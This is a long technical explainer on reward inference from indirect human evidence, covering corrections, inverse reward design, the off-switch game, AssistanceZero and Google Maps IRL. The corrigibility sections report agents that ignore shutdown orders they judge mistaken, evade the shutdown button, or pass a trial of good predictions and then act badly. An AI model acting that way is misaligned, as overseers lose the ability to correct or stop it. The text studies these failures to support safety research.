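| Evidence | What the person could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two routes | That route |
| Demonstration | Take any possible route | That route |
| Correction | Push the agent by any amount, or leave it alone | The planned route, bent smoothly through the new point |
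| Switching off | Switch the agent off, or leave it on | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Say anything that makes sense in the situation | Any route that fits the words, all equally likely |

Suppose an agent is taking coffee to a desk on the far side of a white rug. Going round the rug costs 1 in time. The agent doesn't know whether the person minds it crossing the rug (a cost of 2 or 0), or whether they want coffee at the desk (worth 3 or 0). It starts at even odds on both questions and assumes β = 2. The person could then provide evidence in three ways:

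- *A comparison.* The agent shows them both routes and they pick the longer one. The probability of this is 88% if they mind the rug and 12% if they don't.
- *A correction.* The agent heads for the rug and they push it all the way round. They could also have left it alone, or given it a small push that cost 0.5 in time and still left it on the rug. The probability of the full push is 84% if they mind and 9% if they don't.
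- *A demonstration.* They carry the coffee round the rug themselves, when they could have crossed it or stayed where they were.

| Evidence | Probability that they mind the rug | Probability that they want coffee at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Comparison | 88% | 50% |
| Correction | 90% | 50% |
| Demonstration | 84% | 85% |

The agent learns about crossing the rug from all three cases, even though nobody crosses it in any of them. Only the demonstration provides evidence about the desk, because every option in the other two cases ends at the desk.

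The list of options also affects how the agent understands language. An agent that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this because its denominator includes the other things the person could have said.

If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is fixed, the agent can multiply their probabilities. Together, the comparison and the correction make the agent 99% sure that the person minds the rug. In a simulated case study, Jeon and colleagues taught a robot arm to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They began with a hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes, but many other rewards fitted it equally well and produced bad movements in two new scenes. After one improved movement and one comparison, every remaining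 reward gave the right movement in all four scenes. In a separate test on grids, demonstrations were the most useful evidence at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later.

### An unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of reasoning to the state of the environment when an agent arrives. In one example, someone asks a household robot to go to a door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. The vase is unbroken, although a person has been walking around the room. If that person hadn't cared about the vase, they would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot should go around it.

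The agent sees only the present state s₀, so it adds up every past that could have led there:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

The maximum causal entropy model gives the probability of each past. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward parameters θ, weights each past by how probable it is given that guess and s₀, and adjusts θ to make the heavily weighted pasts more likely. It repeats the weighting and adjustment until θ converges.

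An agent could learn about the coffee pot in the same way. Suppose scorching leaves a permanent mark, and the agent finds an unmarked pot on its first day. In the first section's example, a person who hates scorched coffee switches the plate off on 90% of mornings, and one who doesn't mind does so on 30%. A plate left on scorches the coffee 80% of the time. The probability that the pot stays unmarked after a morning is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 for the first person and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 for the second. Starting from even odds, the agent becomes 68% sure that the person hates scorched coffee if the pot has been in use for one morning, and 98% sure if it has been in use for five. If the pot is new, the agent learns nothing from the missing mark.

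Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm in small grid worlds, where the agent knew how the world worked and the researchers had chosen the features. They compared it with an agent that followed its instructions literally and with two that also tried to avoid side effects. One was penalised for any change to the features, and the other for making states harder to reach.

| What the agent should do | Literal | Penalises change | Penalises lost options | Infers from the state |
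|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collect apples, with no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, with no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent that penalised change broke the train at once to stop it from moving. In the apple task, the inferring agent worked out from just two apples in a basket that someone wanted apples picked. The same agent failed in the last task because it knew where the person had started, and no sensible route from there went near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that the person cared about it. When the agent instead considered every possible starting point, including those that put the vase in the person's way, it avoided the vase.

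The assumed length of the past also matters. If it is too short, the agent learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it is too long, the agent still learns what to avoid but misjudges what to do. For example, if it assumes that someone had 100 steps and picked only two apples, it infers that they can't have wanted apples much. The method also misses preferences that nobody had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the air, which is there without human effort.

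Adding up all possible pasts is feasible only in small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead uses neural networks trained to work backwards from the present state. In simulated robotics tasks, the agent could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state from a skilled performance.

### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is also making a choice, usually with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer who expects her robot to meet only dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages walking on grass. If the robot then comes across lava, a literal reading of the reward gives lava an arbitrary value, although the engineer never decided how to value it.

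They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights that describe what they really want, and φ̃ the feature totals the agent collects in the training environment when it follows w̃. Then:

P(w̃ | w*, training environment) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Suppose the robot's training route crosses ten dirt cells and two grass cells. The exponent is then β times

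10 w*(dirt) + 2 w*(grass) + 0 × w*(lava)

The weight on lava drops out. It also drops out of the normalising constant, which covers the other rewards the designer could have written, because none of them could lead the agent to lava in an environment without any. If the agent's prior beliefs about the weights are independent, its belief about lava therefore doesn't change, whatever number the designer gave. The agent becomes more certain about grass and dirt but remains uncertain about lava.

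The exact calculation is slow because the constant covers so many possible rewards. As an approximation, the agent can work out how it would behave in training under w̃, pretend it has seen β expert demonstrations of that behaviour, and run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test grids added 5% lava. The agent planned for the worst of the rewards it still considered plausible. When each terrain had its own feature, it reliably avoided the lava, while an agent that took the written reward literally often walked into it. In a harder version, each cell showed only 50 numbers that depended on its terrain, and nothing identified lava as a separate type. The cautious agent still avoided lava more often than the literal one. Both did worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to sort cells into the known terrains. The classifier sometimes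 labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal agent. The cautious agent's inference became harder because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

An agent this cautious prepares for the worst, so it will also pass up unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The tests used simulated designers, and the likelihood assumes that designers' mistakes are random. A designer who always forgets a kind of hazard that the environment contains would mislead the agent.

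Asking the designer for more than one reward can narrow the remaining uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats them all as evidence about one true reward. Writing separate rewards is easier than finding one that works everywhere, and if one of the environments contained lava, the designer would have to decide how bad lava is.

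### Learning the mapping from examples

All these methods need a rule for how people turn preferences into actions, sentences or written rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the connection from examples. The training data consist of many tasks, each with recordings of someone's behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One neural network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The labelled states don't have to appear in the recordings, so the system can learn to use a gesture to predict the rewards of states the person never reached.

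The method assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the predicted reward approaches the expected value of the true reward given the observed behaviour. A policy that maximises this expected reward is the best available on the evidence. The proof requires labelled states from everywhere the agent might go, a sufficiently flexible network and training that finds the best possible fit.

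In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. An agent trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an agent trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gesture made no progress. The system also handled consistently wrong behaviour, such as reaching for a point on the opposite side from the goal, because it could learn to reverse the mistake. Random movements were harder to handle because they destroy information about the goal.

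The method needed many labels for difficult tasks. In the pick-and-place task, when the arm circled the wrong position, agents closed 78% of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but 2% after training on 80 tasks with 100 each. Where the labels left gaps, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the agent went there.

The method also did better than the learned human models on the grid benchmark from the section on choosing a human model. This doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's impossibility theorem, because the labels supply information that behaviour can't. But these experiments used simulated labels and scripted behaviour. Researchers can get labels for a particular task by giving it to people and recording how they communicate it, but nobody has comparable labels for what people value in general.

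### Language models as a source of expectations

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like and why, so they can provide a prior when an agent has almost no information about a person. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a language model to describe a person's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many francs they would pay to save an hour of travel. If the answer is 30, a minute is worth half a franc, so a train that is 40 minutes faster and 15 francs more expensive is better by 5 francs. They centre the prior on these values, and the agent updates it with the Boltzmann formula as the person makes choices.

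They tested this on seven sets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's choices, the agent predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than with an uninformed prior. When the language model was given the person's past choices and asked to predict the next one directly, it was never significantly more accurate than the agent, and was up to 18 points less accurate.

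Most of the benefit came from knowing about the task, since on most datasets a prior that ignored the person's age, income and other details was almost as good. When the researchers asked the language model for a plausible range for each value, the ranges were too narrow. They had to be widened about sixteenfold before the agent could learn properly from people's choices, so the researchers set the uncertainty themselves. Six of the seven datasets recorded answers to hypothetical choices, and the other recorded real trips.

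A language model can also suggest which features matter. Someone who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably cares more about class sizes than about alphabetical order, but nothing in a standard reward model favours the first explanation. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked a language model for reasons to choose each of many options, condensed these into ten dimensions such as privacy or emotional depth, and learned people's preferences along those dimensions only. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the method predicted held-out choices significantly better than one that used random dimensions. Participants could also read what the system had inferred from each choice and correct it, which improved the predictions further. This addresses the problem of the heated garage, where the interpretation of a step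 towards the kitchen depended on the designer's features, but the interpretation now depends on which reasons the language model generates.

The value of conversation and writing as evidence is less settled. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models could generally uncover a user's unstated preferences through conversation, but their success varied widely between tasks. Other language models played the users and judges.

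A person's edits show what they would change in the agent's draft, but the parts they leave alone may not reflect their preferences. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a simulated user wants a summary in a style for young children, and the agent's draft reads like the answer to a question. The user simplifies the words but keeps the format, so an agent learning from the edited text could conclude that they like that format. This is a mild form of the problem in the previous section, where the agent's action changes the feedback it receives. A sample of the person's own writing avoids this problem because it doesn't start from the agent's draft.

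*Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of doctors' edits to clinical notes, warns against treating every edit as correct and notes that some earlier work used only simulated edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways of learning from edits and finds that no single one is always best, but a combination did best in both domains it tested.

### When combining sources helps

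*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if each of two sources of evidence rules out some rewards that the other can't, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone. In the hallway example, a single choice between the kitchen and the garage would add information about the reward that no number of further mornings at the two doors could. The paper also says that most sources leave similar ambiguities if they all concern one environment, so evidence from a different environment may be more useful than another kind of evidence from the same one.

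Multiplying probabilities can go badly wrong if one of the human models is mistaken. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and keep giving in. Suppose the agent also considers a third possibility, that she wants pasta:

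| What Alice wants | Probability of what she said | Probability of what she ate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

If the three hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the agent is now 93% sure that Alice wants pasta, even though neither source alone suggested it. This is because each of the other two hypotheses is almost impossible under at least one of the models.

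Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the agent should become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method infers a reward from each of two sources, simulates mixtures of the behaviour the two rewards would produce, and keeps the rewards that explain those mixtures. Judged by the person's true reward, acting on any of the kept rewards is never worse than acting on the worse of the two originals. In a simulated kitchen, one inferred reward was highest for cake and the other for toast, and both gave pasta a small value. The agent made dough, which it could use for cake or toast but not for pasta. A more cautious version kept the flour, which is safer if both rewards may overstate the value of their top dish but less useful if at least one is right.

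### When the sources share a mistake

Sources of evidence can agree and still all be wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the agent is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. For example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only pack they notice. The agent sees a cheaper, larger pack beside it, assumes the shopper saw it too, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

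Mistakes about which options the person had cause no loss on average if the person would choose the same thing from the real list as from the agent's list, and the agent is as likely to list too many options as too few. The worst results in the simulations came when the best route wasn't available to the person and the agent also overlooked some of the bad routes that were available. The person then picked the better of two bad routes through lava. That was the worst route on the agent's list, so the agent inferred that the person liked lava and long walks. The average regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the agent's list included everything the person could do.

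Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the agent a long list to make this reversal less likely. But a long list doesn't help with the peanuts, because the agent's mistake there was to include a pack the shopper never considered.

The same mistake can affect several kinds of evidence at once. Suppose a low glass barrier blocks the way onto the white rug, and the agent's camera can't detect it. The person carries the coffee round the barrier and pushes the agent round it too. Neither action is evidence of how the person feels about the rug, but together they make the agent 98% sure that the person doesn't want it crossed. The spotless rug makes the agent even surer. Each source seems to confirm the others because the agent wrongly assumes in every case that someone could have crossed.

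Asking about the rug directly would help, because the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone can reach it. Watching for longer might not help. Freedman and colleagues note that an agent can easily detect a wrong list when the person does something that isn't on it, but going round the rug is always on this agent's list.

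## Acting on the inferred reward and testing it

In the game with paperclips and staples, suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ, the value of a paperclip, is below 1/3. The agent sees two staples, so it knows that θ is between 0 and 1/3. It must now choose its own batch without getting any more evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the agent should then treat the average of its possible reward functions as the true one. The average θ is 1/6, so a staple is worth 5/6 on average, and 90 staples are worth 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

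To see why, let N(x) be the expected discounted number of visits to state x under some policy. Averaging the policy's value over all possible θ gives:

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x N(x) R(x; θ) = Σ_x N(x) R̄(x)

where R̄(x) is the average reward of x. The agent can take N(x) outside the average because, without new evidence, it behaves the same way whatever θ is. If more evidence is coming, the agent can adapt its behaviour to what it learns, and the average reward is no longer enough to find the best policy.

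Once the evidence stops, only a room's average value matters. A room that is certainly worth 0.5 is as good a choice as one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, if the agent's probabilities are right.

### When the average misleads

After the person in the hallway turned left once, the agent estimated an average reward of 0.754 for the kitchen and 0.246 for the workshop. Its estimate for the shed stayed at the designer's starting value of 0.5. If the kitchen is closed, an agent that picks the option with the highest average reward will therefore take the person to the shed, about which it has learned nothing. Any evidence against familiar options makes unfamiliar ones look better by comparison, so an agent with many unfamiliar options will often choose one of them.

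Some designers instead give unvisited states a fixed default reward. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant of maximum-entropy IRL that can set this reward to zero. But zero is cautious only if most other rewards are positive. In a model where travelling on any road has a negative reward, an unvisited road set to zero would have a higher reward than every visited road.

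To compare the alternatives, suppose the agent finds the coffee pot's hot plate on and the person gone, and is 90% sure that the person values a scorched pot at 6 rather than 0. Asking the person reduces the reward by c.

| What the agent does | Value if they mind scorching | Value if they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the plate on | 1.8 | 6.12 | 5.69 |
| Switches it off | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
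| Asks, then does what suits them | 5.4 − c | 6.12 − c | 6.05 − c |

An agent that can't ask the human and maximises average reward leaves the plate on. An agent that plans for the worst case switches it off, which lowers its average reward by 0.29 but avoids a possible loss of 1.8. Asking is better on average than either choice if the reward lost by asking is less than 0.36.

Suppose the pot is an heirloom that would crack if the coffee scorched, and the person would value the crack at −100. The true value of leaving the plate on is then −70.2. If the designer had given this possibility a probability of just 1%, the average for leaving the plate on would have fallen to about 4.9, and the agent would have switched it off. If the designer left it out, its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. The agent works out the benefit of asking from the same incomplete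 list, so it will not ask if a phone call lowers the reward by 0.5, even though the wrong choice is 75.6 worse for the person.

The cautious agent switched the plate off only because one possibility on its list made scorching bad. If the list had contained only the values 6 and 5.5, leaving the plate on would have been worth at least 5.76, and the cautious agent would have left it on too.

A rule that the agent should avoid states it has no evidence about doesn't depend on such a list. An agent following this rule here would switch the plate off, whereas one that did nothing would probably let the coffee scorch. But the rule would also make the agent miss every unfamiliar benefit, and in a new house it might have no familiar options at all. A designer could instead have the agent ask whenever its estimate for an important state still comes mostly from the prior, however small the calculated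 benefit of asking.

### Why uncertainty makes an agent accept correction

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though rational agents have reasons to resist. An agent that is unsure of the person's reward has a reason to cooperate, which researchers usually explain with the off-switch game. The agent can carry out an action with unknown value U, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so proposing it is worth

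E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 6 on average, because the person stops it whenever it would do harm. If the agent already knew U, it would do equally well by proposing the action or deciding for itself.

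*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post that examines this argument, changes three of its assumptions in turn:

- *The game has many rounds.* If the person orders a shutdown in the first of 100 rounds, the agent learns that its first proposal was bad. It still has 99 rounds in which to propose something else, so it stays on. Giving the person a separate "wait" option solves this, because an order to shut down then means that no other proposal is worth waiting for.
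- *The person makes mistakes.* The agent may then ignore an order that it considers a mistake. Limiting questions to simple actions would make mistakes rarer.
- *Questions cost something.* Asking about every small action would make the agent useless, so it will sometimes act without asking.

The second change matters more as the agent becomes more confident. In the example with values of 10 and −10, suppose the agent thinks the action is bad with probability p, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability e. Proposing the action and following the answer has an expected value of 10(1 − p − e), compared with 10(1 − 2p) for acting at once, so the agent should let the person decide only if e is smaller than p. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, an agent with p = 40% will follow their answer, but an agent with p = 5% will act without asking.

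The post argues that its agents still fail fairly safely, since they usually wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected. One commenter replied that human mistakes do little harm if the agent knows what kind of mistakes to expect. The commenter thought the serious problem was an agent with a wrong model of the person or a wrong prior.

### When the agent's model is wrong

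In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a person recommends actions and an agent decides whether to follow the recommendations. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and whatever it believes about θ.

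The faulty agent meets θ = 1 in 5% of games, and these games contribute −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever they do. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects no benefit from using it. The theorems about deference don't apply, because they assume the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct.

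If the designer instead hard-codes the agent to obey shutdown orders, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any agent that takes the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent can avoid the place where the shutdown button works, a faulty agent will do so. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive:

- A large reward for shutting down makes even a working agent shut down at once.
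- A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise expect to earn works if avoiding the button costs something, but fails if it brings even a tiny gain.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

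A wrong human model can have the same effect without a programming error. Suppose the person goes left out of habit and the agent uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2. After ten mornings, the agent assigns a probability of 99.7% to the kitchen being worth 1 and the workshop 0. On the eleventh, the person asks to go to the workshop. If the agent treats the request like any other choice, it attributes the request to a slip, and the probability falls only to 98.6%.

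Sometimes the person has no action that would correct the agent, as in the block-building example. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a general limit on how much one action can help. Suppose k actions are equally good for the true goal, and all of them are among the m best actions for a rival goal. Seeing one of the k actions multiplies the odds of the true goal by at most m/k, however rational the agent assumes the person to be. For the squat shape, m/k is 2, so odds below 1 to 2 can't rise above even.

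### How to test an inferred reward

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, matches kinds of tests to the claims they can support. Accurate predictions of unseen trips show that a model works for the same people on the same roads. Testing the model in a new setting shows whether it transfers. To find out whether it has recovered people's preferences, researchers need either a real intervention, such as a toll, or data generated from a known reward.

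A test for an agent that learns from indirect evidence could have five parts:

1. *Hold out whole situations.* If the tester hides a random tenth of the mornings in the hallway, an agent that has only learned "they go left" will do well. The tester should instead hide every choice between, say, the kitchen and the garage. Rewards that fit the hallway equally well can make opposite predictions about that choice.
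2. *Measure regret where actions have different effects.* The agent plans with its learned reward in a changed environment, and the tester measures how much true reward it loses. Easier measures are poor substitutes. In the CIRL navigation experiment, regret correlated only weakly with how well the agent predicted paths and how close its rewards were to the true ones.
3. *Vary the assumed rationality.* After one left turn, the workshop's expected reward is 0.246 if β = 2 and 0.167 if the person never makes mistakes. If the alternative is a garage worth 0.2, the agent chooses the workshop in the first case and the garage in the second. The assumption about β has then decided the matter, and the agent needs more evidence.
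4. *Compare independent sources before combining them.* The agent should infer a reward from actions alone and another from answers to questions, and check whether they lead to the same decision. Agreement means little if both sources could share an error, as with the glass barrier in front of the rug.
5. *Check whether confidence grows while predictions stop improving.* With the three hypotheses from the hallway and β = 2, the agent can never predict a left turn with more than 88% probability. If the person goes left on 40 mornings in a row, the agent becomes practically certain about the rewards. Yet even its favourite hypothesis gives such a run a probability of only 0.6%, which is a strong sign that the human model is wrong.

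The second part requires a known reward, so it is mostly done in simulation. With real people, the tester can change something and see whether the learned reward predicts how they respond, but this is still a test of prediction.

Good predictions alone can't show that the inferred reward is right. Carey made this point against a proposed safeguard in which the agent obeys orders for a trial period and then acts independently only if it has predicted them well. In Carey's example, the agent can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The person always takes the good action, so the agent predicts its records perfectly and passes the trial. Once it acts independently, it takes the bad action every time. To find the error, someone would have to look at what happens to the person when the agent acts.

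### A building assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent, AssistanceZero, to help a person build houses while it is still unsure of the goal. The person and the agent place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and only the person can see the plan of the house. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one. The agent has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

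The researchers first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent with a simulated person. The agent learned to build almost nothing, probably because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The best of several modified versions built 7% of the house. One modification rewarded the agent only for its own blocks, which the researchers warn could teach an agent to stop the person from building.

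AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. At each step:

1. The network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
2. The search tries out sequences of actions, using the predicted actions of the person.
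3. It scores each action by its average reward over the predicted goals. For example, if a position should hold stone with probability 70%, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. The network updates its predictions after each imagined step, so the search can take into account what the agent would learn along the way.

With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from about 200 to 158. It did as well when tested without the search, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the test.

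An agent trained with a poor simulation of a person may not help real people, so the researchers compared eight human models. They used recordings of five people building houses, 18 sessions in all. This table shows three of the models:

| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Share of house built alone in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, with random variation (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% |
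| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The first model, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, was the worst predictor of the eight and far too fast. When the researchers tested each agent with every human model, the agents trained with models that combined imitation and planning generally did best.

They then compared AssistanceZero with agents trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. With the human model in the table's third row, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while an agent that imitated a human helper built 3%. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which would have been difficult to apply to this task.

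Finally, 16 people each built a house from the test set five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating agent, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the imitating agent's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others with the same mistake.

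The experiment tested the agent on houses it had not seen in training, so the goals themselves were new, and the study with people checked that it also worked with human partners. These results are good evidence that an agent can act sensibly while uncertain about an enormous number of possible goals, but they give little evidence about goals the designer hasn't thought of. The network learned to predict goals from training games labelled with the correct goal, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

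### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues could not check their inferred rewards against drivers' true rewards, which nobody knows. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how they learned from two weeks of recorded trips on a network of about 200 million road segments. They split the trips by date into training and test sets, and counted a prediction as correct only if the whole route matched the driver's.

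The improvement of 16 to 24% mentioned in the first section is relative. The lower figure is for driving worldwide, where the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The higher figure is for two-wheelers such as mopeds, with data from only some regions. Both are improvements over the fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

Like maximum-entropy IRL, the method compares how much drivers use each road with how much the model predicted, so it also learns from roads they avoid. The largest version has a separate parameter for every segment. If neither the drivers nor the predicted routes go near a segment, its parameter stays at zero, so its reward depends only on general properties such as travel time and road type.

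Results for driving in nine test cities show where the improvement came from:

| How the system values roads | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights for general road properties | 45.5% |
| Learned adjustment for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus an adjustment for every segment | 50.3% |

The choice of human model made little difference. The top-scoring method assumes that drivers consider every route for the next ten segments and follow the best route after that. With the same reward model, the maximum-entropy method reached 50.1% and the action-by-action Boltzmann model reached 49.9%.

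The adjustments for individual segments improved the predictions far more than the general weights did, but they can't help with a road that isn't in the data. Some of them also compensate for errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system gave that segment a large positive reward. This corrected the route, but if someone later fixed the map and kept the learned reward, the system would overrate the road.

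Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. They also found that a reward learned in one region predicted routes less well in others. They attribute this to local preferences, but local map errors could also contribute. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers may have just followed the route it suggested.

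The higher match rate is therefore strong evidence that the system predicts routes better, but weaker evidence that it has correctly inferred why drivers choose them. As Tran and colleagues point out, a driver who avoids a toll road may dislike the price, have a school deadline or not know about the road. A flexible reward function can fit any of these explanations, but they would lead to different predictions if the toll were abolished. Tran and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, found little evidence on how well learned rewards predict responses to real interventions.
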